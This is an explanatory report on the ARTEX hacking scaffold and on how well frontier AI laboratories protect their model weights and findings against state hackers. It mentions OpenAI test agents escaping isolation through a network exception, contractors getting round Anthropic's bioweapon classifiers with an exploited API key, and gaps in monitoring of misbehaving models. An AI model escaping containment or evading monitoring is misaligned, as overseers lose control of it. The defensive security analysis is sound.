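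However, a tool can do harm without new techniques. Published scaffolds improve as models do, and ARTEX made it easy to connect a new model. It also combined the planning, the tools and a control page in one download. Similar tools existed in August, but the surge in known intrusions came in October, after ARTEX had spread. Incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Nobody can say how much of that increase is due to ARTEX, because better models, the other scaffolds and publicity about successful attacks all arrived in the same months.

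There is less evidence that ARTEX helped defenders. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much it helped authorised testers, although some of the 1,600 exposed consoles may have been theirs. The best evidence that such tools help defenders is still the university test of ARTEMIS by Lin and colleagues. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency now advises organisations to run regular penetration tests against this threat, and an agent could make these tests affordable. Defenders did benefit from ARTEX being open source, because analysts could take the code apart and write detection rules from it, which they cannot do with a state's private tool.

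ARTEMIS was published in December 2025, seven months before ARTEX, but it is not on CISA's list of tools that attackers use. This suggests that the harm depends on more than whether the code is public, though one case can't show that publication is safe, and the list covers only what CISA has noticed. ARTEX may have been easier to use, or Chinese-speaking hackers may have come across it first.

ARTEX probably did more harm than good in its first four months, mainly by helping criminals and by letting state-backed groups attack more organisations at once. The harm to targets of the most capable states is the least certain, because those states had alternatives to ARTEX.

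The author's withdrawal had almost no visible effect. An earlier one might not have worked either, because the licence allowed copying from the first day and attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. The decision that mattered was Autumn-27's choice of open release on 26 July. A developer who has doubts about a tool can give it to known testers first, as the Toronto researchers plan to do with their worm, and publish it later if nothing goes wrong, though this delays access for honest users. After the open release, the remaining controls lay with the companies that provide the models and the owners of the networks that ARTEX searched for old mistakes.

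## December 2026: how well laboratories are protected against states

State-backed groups could download ARTEX for free, but the strongest models they might have run with it were still on their developers' servers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably protect those models from a determined state. Two people familiar with the matter said security assessments had put both companies at or slightly below SL3 on RAND's scale. A laboratory at SL3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but it needs SL4 to stop an ordinary operation by a leading state.

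### Who made the assessments

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what would stop a highly capable state such as China. Rosen now heads research at IAPS, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. IAPS is the think tank that published the March study of HACCAs.

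Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Reuters could not independently verify the rating. Anthropic then told Reuters that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). RAND did not answer Reuters, so Anthropic is the only named source for RAND's involvement in the assessments. It is unclear whether RAND had any inside access to OpenAI.

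An assessor without access has to rely on documents, interviews and whatever employees are willing to disclose. The rating could be too low, because a company may keep some defences secret. Anthropic said it limits what it publishes about its controls to make them harder to exploit. The rating could also be too high, because only an inspection would turn up a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights, like the version of its research model that OpenAI overlooked in July. RAND's rating is therefore approximate, but its lack of access is no reason to assume that the laboratories are safer than the rating suggests.

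Neither company claimed a higher level in the replies that the press reported. According to Protothema, Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

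A rating near SL3 also fits the FAR.AI speaker's guess that most frontier laboratories were moving from SL2 to SL3. RAND had allowed five years for defences against the most capable states. By December 2026, half of that time had passed, and the two companies had apparently not reached the first level designed to stop a state.

### What Anthropic had already conceded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers posed by the company's own models. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in the report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It said it was investing in stronger protections and did not believe any leading AI developer had reached the necessary level.

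The admission is better evidence than an anonymous account of a rating, because it came from people who could see the defences and had no commercial reason to understate them. The claim about other developers is weaker, because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors and looks better if they are equally exposed.

The part about insiders matters for the rating because RAND's third class of attacker includes them. A company that sophisticated insiders could steal from would therefore not fully meet SL3. The two statements could still be consistent if Anthropic meant only insiders with unusual skill or state backing.

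The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one failure that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. In April an outsider tipped off the company about a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which prepare training material. The contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software call a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach one of these models, Mythos Preview, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data or got into the company's core networks.

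These details resemble the private forum case that Bloomberg reported in April, and the two may be the same incident. Anthropic reacted quickly after a tip, but the route had already been open for several weeks. A foreign intelligence service would try to prevent such a tip.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also has gaps. The company runs automated reviews of what its models do for staff, mainly to catch misbehaving models. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the August report from a security specialist's point of view, notes that these reviews do not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. An employee recruited by a state could have a company agent search for valuable files, and would do so where its activity isn't reviewed.

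According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's risk report covers events up to 15 July, so the concession was more than four months old when the Financial Times published its story. Anthropic has since said that it tightened security around its most capable models, but outsiders cannot measure the improvement. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic may request an outside review of the report but has not done so.

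Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use. On one index of general ability it is ahead by about a month of ordinary progress, though thezvi suspects that the index understates the gap. A state would have to steal Model 2's weights or recruit someone with access, because the state cannot rent the model under a false name or distil it from public answers. A laboratory's own security therefore matters most for such models.

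These accounts describe defences that a state could probably defeat, but none describes a state stealing frontier weights. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thought it very likely that Chinese intelligence was targeting American AI laboratories, but he was judging attempts, largely from China's record of stealing other technology. The absence of a public case would not be very reassuring, because a spy agency would keep stolen weights private rather than post them online. RAND's interviewees also said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of never became public.

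### Why the NSA's warning raised the stakes

Two days before the Financial Times story, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had reported discoveries that affect how secure some of today's cryptography is. These discoveries were something else worth stealing from AI laboratories. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and most of its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

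*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also issued a calmer statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless urged operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. For systems that could not yet be upgraded, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

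Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Neither company named the affected methods.

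Gupta writes that officials had disclosed that the two companies built software capable of breaking some encryption standards, which goes further than the official statements did. A weakness can mean only that an attack needs less computing than the designers had calculated, but still more than anyone has. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The experts gave this view before the companies' joint statement, which does not contradict it. By contrast, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called it "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

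The discoveries make laboratory security more important, partly because they are so small. A mathematical method fits in a document, and an employee could memorise its main idea. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the tight outflow limit that RAND suggests for a research server, a full set of weights would take centuries to copy, but a 100-kilobyte paper would take 15 minutes. Most of the protections that laboratories have built for weights therefore do little to protect a finding like this. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted who can see the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

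Repairs also cannot protect data that an adversary has already copied. The NSA said that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. If a ministry encrypts a message with an old method in 2030 and needs it to stay secret for ten years, that method has to remain unbroken until 2040. Switching to a better method in 2031 would protect only later messages. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Philip Reiner, head of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, said that stolen data was now on "an even tighter clock" and that AI companies should guard their models as national security assets.

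A thief who took the weights could use the model to look for more findings. Both companies say they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. The thief could avoid those safeguards or try to remove them, as with the safeguards against hacking.

A foreign intelligence service may not need to steal anything. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a rival with a comparable model might do so too. American agencies expect these abilities to spread to criminals and adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI). Secrecy can therefore only give organisations time to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish changing their own by mid-2027. Under President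 Trump's June order, high-value systems have until 2030 to replace their key-exchange methods and until 2031 to replace digital signatures, and federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. So the findings may have to stay secret for four years or more to protect some systems, at companies that apparently could not keep out a capable state in December 2026.

The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and a weakness in common encryption would help it with interception. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but their joint statement did not address this potential use. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing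 the research. In their statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### What SL4 and SL5 would take

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and limiting employees' access. RAND lists more measures. Most counter a particular kind of attack, and each can be bypassed, so RAND calls for several independent layers.

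If the layers are independent and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each one, he gets through the two required at SL3 25 percent of the time, the four at SL4 about 6 percent of the time, and the eight at SL5 about 0.4 percent of the time. This benefit disappears if one administrator can switch off several layers, because the attacker then only has to compromise that administrator.

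**Isolated networks.** SL5 requires the laboratory to keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside. This protects against hackers who break in from the internet through a flaw or a stolen password, because an intruder then needs a person or a device inside the building. The weak points are the exceptions that staff make to get work done, such as bringing in software updates. OpenAI's test agents escaped through one such exception in the summer. Isolation also rules out selling the model online from the same machines, so it would suit a model like Anthropic's Model 2 much better than one with millions of customers.

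**Encrypted computing.** Laboratories can keep weights encrypted on disk, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. An intruder who controls the server can copy them at that moment. Confidential computing closes this gap in four steps:

1. The chip produces a signed record of the software it is running.
2. A separate key server compares the record with a list of approved software.
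3. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key to the chip.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read.

With confidential computing, even an administrator of the server, or an employee of the cloud company that owns it, would see only encrypted data. The method does not help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, or if a state can break into the chip. It also does not prevent distillation, because the model's answers have to leave the chip. RAND (2024) listed confidential computing among the measures that laboratories should prioritise.

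**Limits on outbound data** slow bulk copying over a network, so that a theft that would take seconds takes days or months. A laboratory can set a much tighter limit on an internal model than on a commercial one, because the internal model has no customers to serve.

**Two-person approval.** Under this rule, nobody can copy the weights or change who has access to them without a colleague's approval. It helps against bribery, blackmail and planted employees, because recruiting one person is no longer enough. It also helps against an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. How much it helps depends on how many people have access. The table assumes, for illustration, that a state has a 1 percent chance of recruiting any given employee, that these chances are independent, and that any two employees can approve a copy.

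| People with access | Chance of theft if one can act alone | Chance if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

The rule cuts the risk by a factor of ten if 20 people can make copies, the most that RAND would allow, but achieves almost nothing if 500 can. In practice, recruiting one employee makes it more likely that others will be recruited, since the first can point out which colleagues are in debt or unhappy. The rule also fails if people approve one another's requests without reading them.

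Background checks can turn up a false identity, hidden debts or ties to a foreign service before hiring. They can't predict whether a foreign service will approach an employee three years later, so RAND recommends continuing checks on staff as well. Vetting is especially awkward for AI companies because they hire worldwide. If a company excludes people from a rival country because the state there could threaten their relatives, it loses researchers and treats innocent people as suspects.

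**Supply-chain checks.** A state may find it easier to tamper with a server before delivery, or to break into a supplier, than to attack the laboratory. A laboratory can inspect hardware, verify that software is the version its maker released, and hold suppliers to its own security rules. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview show why rules for suppliers matter. Arnold stresses that the other measures are slow, since secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build while models improve within months.

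**Government expertise.** RAND recommends hiring outsiders to attack the laboratory as a real opponent would. Commercial testers mostly know public methods, so they may miss what a spy agency would try. Rosen wants laboratories to have access to the government's specialised security expertise. One way to use it would be a government red team, which could try techniques that intelligence services keep secret.

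She also wants them to have classified threat assessments. A laboratory could learn from a briefing which supplier a foreign service has penetrated or which kinds of employee it is approaching, which would be hard to find out by itself. But the people who receive a briefing generally can't repeat it to uncleared colleagues, so the engineer who has to make a change may not learn why. A government that tests a laboratory's defences also learns how to get past them, which would make commandeering easier.

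### The cost in speed and openness

Rosen said that the stricter measures would slow efforts to refine and improve models, at a real economic cost. In an isolated laboratory, a researcher who wants to test an idea has to ask for access, work on a separate machine and wait for somebody to approve the export of the results. A team that runs dozens of experiments a week would lose time on each one.

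Security is also meant to protect a laboratory's lead, which isolation can reduce by slowing its work. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. If isolation delayed a laboratory by four months while its competitors did not slow down, the delay would use up more than half of that lead to prevent a theft that might never happen. Isolation is easier to justify when a stolen model would reveal something that public models will not match soon, as may be true of the cryptographic findings.

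The cost of protection is easier to bear if every laboratory has to pay it. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Opponents of a requirement reply that companies already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property. A company does lose its competitive lead when a state steals its model, but much of the damage falls on the hospitals and governments that the state then attacks, so the company has too little reason to pay for preventing the theft.

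Voluntary promises are also easy to revise. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports of 2026. thezvi praised the company's candour but expected it, or any other laboratory, to find a way around a threshold that a seemingly harmless model had crossed. Arnold thought the disclosure rules that Amodei proposed in 2025 would not solve this problem. Although he has written at length about the harm of excessive government secrecy, he concluded that transparency alone could not protect laboratories and wanted the country to treat them as strategic national assets.

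Tighter security limits openness in other ways too. On the day of the Financial Times story, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems. His proposal, like a similar one METR made after the Hugging Face attack, conflicts with the advice to let fewer people in. Vetting evaluators as strictly as staff would reduce the conflict but not remove it. And when a company keeps its security controls secret, the public has to rely on the company's own account of how good they are. In the argument over RAND's rating, for example, Anthropic could question the rating's basis without showing anyone a better one.

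### Groups without a laboratory's budget

A university team or a lone developer can't build an isolated data centre, but some of RAND's recommendations for frontier AI laboratories cost little, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. The basic protections at SL1 cost even less. They remove easily exploited weaknesses, which states also use, but would not keep out a state that had made the group a priority.

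Deleting sensitive material is the safest way to protect it. RAND's advice to reduce copies concerns model weights, but the same reasoning applies to lists of unrepaired flaws, passwords found during a test and recordings of how testers broke in. Lin and colleagues published only after the university had repaired the weaknesses they reported, and they encrypted the data they kept. Other groups could go further and delete credentials as soon as a test ends. The weights of an open-weight model don't need this protection because anyone can download them.

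The Toronto researchers plan to vet each person who applies for their worm's code. Small groups lack the time to do this, and it may not stop a state. It may be more practical for them to share the least sensitive parts of their work widely and the attack code only with a few people they already know. CISA's advice on logins and permissions, written for organisations facing ARTEX, is just as useful for a shared research server.

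The Toronto team's plan to publish its test network but not its worm is an example of staged release. Anthropic also released in stages a separate, theoretical result about weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic gave the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it in late November. A small group could do the same at almost no cost.

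**Whom to tell.** The Toronto researchers told their university and the Canadian authorities about the worm before publishing. After a break-in, a research group would naturally call its university's security staff too. If the group holds findings about other organisations' networks, it should also warn those organisations at once, since the thief may use the findings within hours. CISA advises choosing in advance who may act on an alarm, which matters even more for a team of three than for a company with staff on duty overnight.

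These examples concern research results and intrusions, and give little guidance to a researcher whom a foreign service tries to recruit. RAND's programmes against insider threats come closest, but they need an employer with security staff to run them. A university researcher can report an approach to the university, but a lone developer would have to contact the national authorities directly. Contacting them doesn't help if the pressure comes from the developer's own government. The developer then needs a lawyer and, unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, probably can't pay for months in court.
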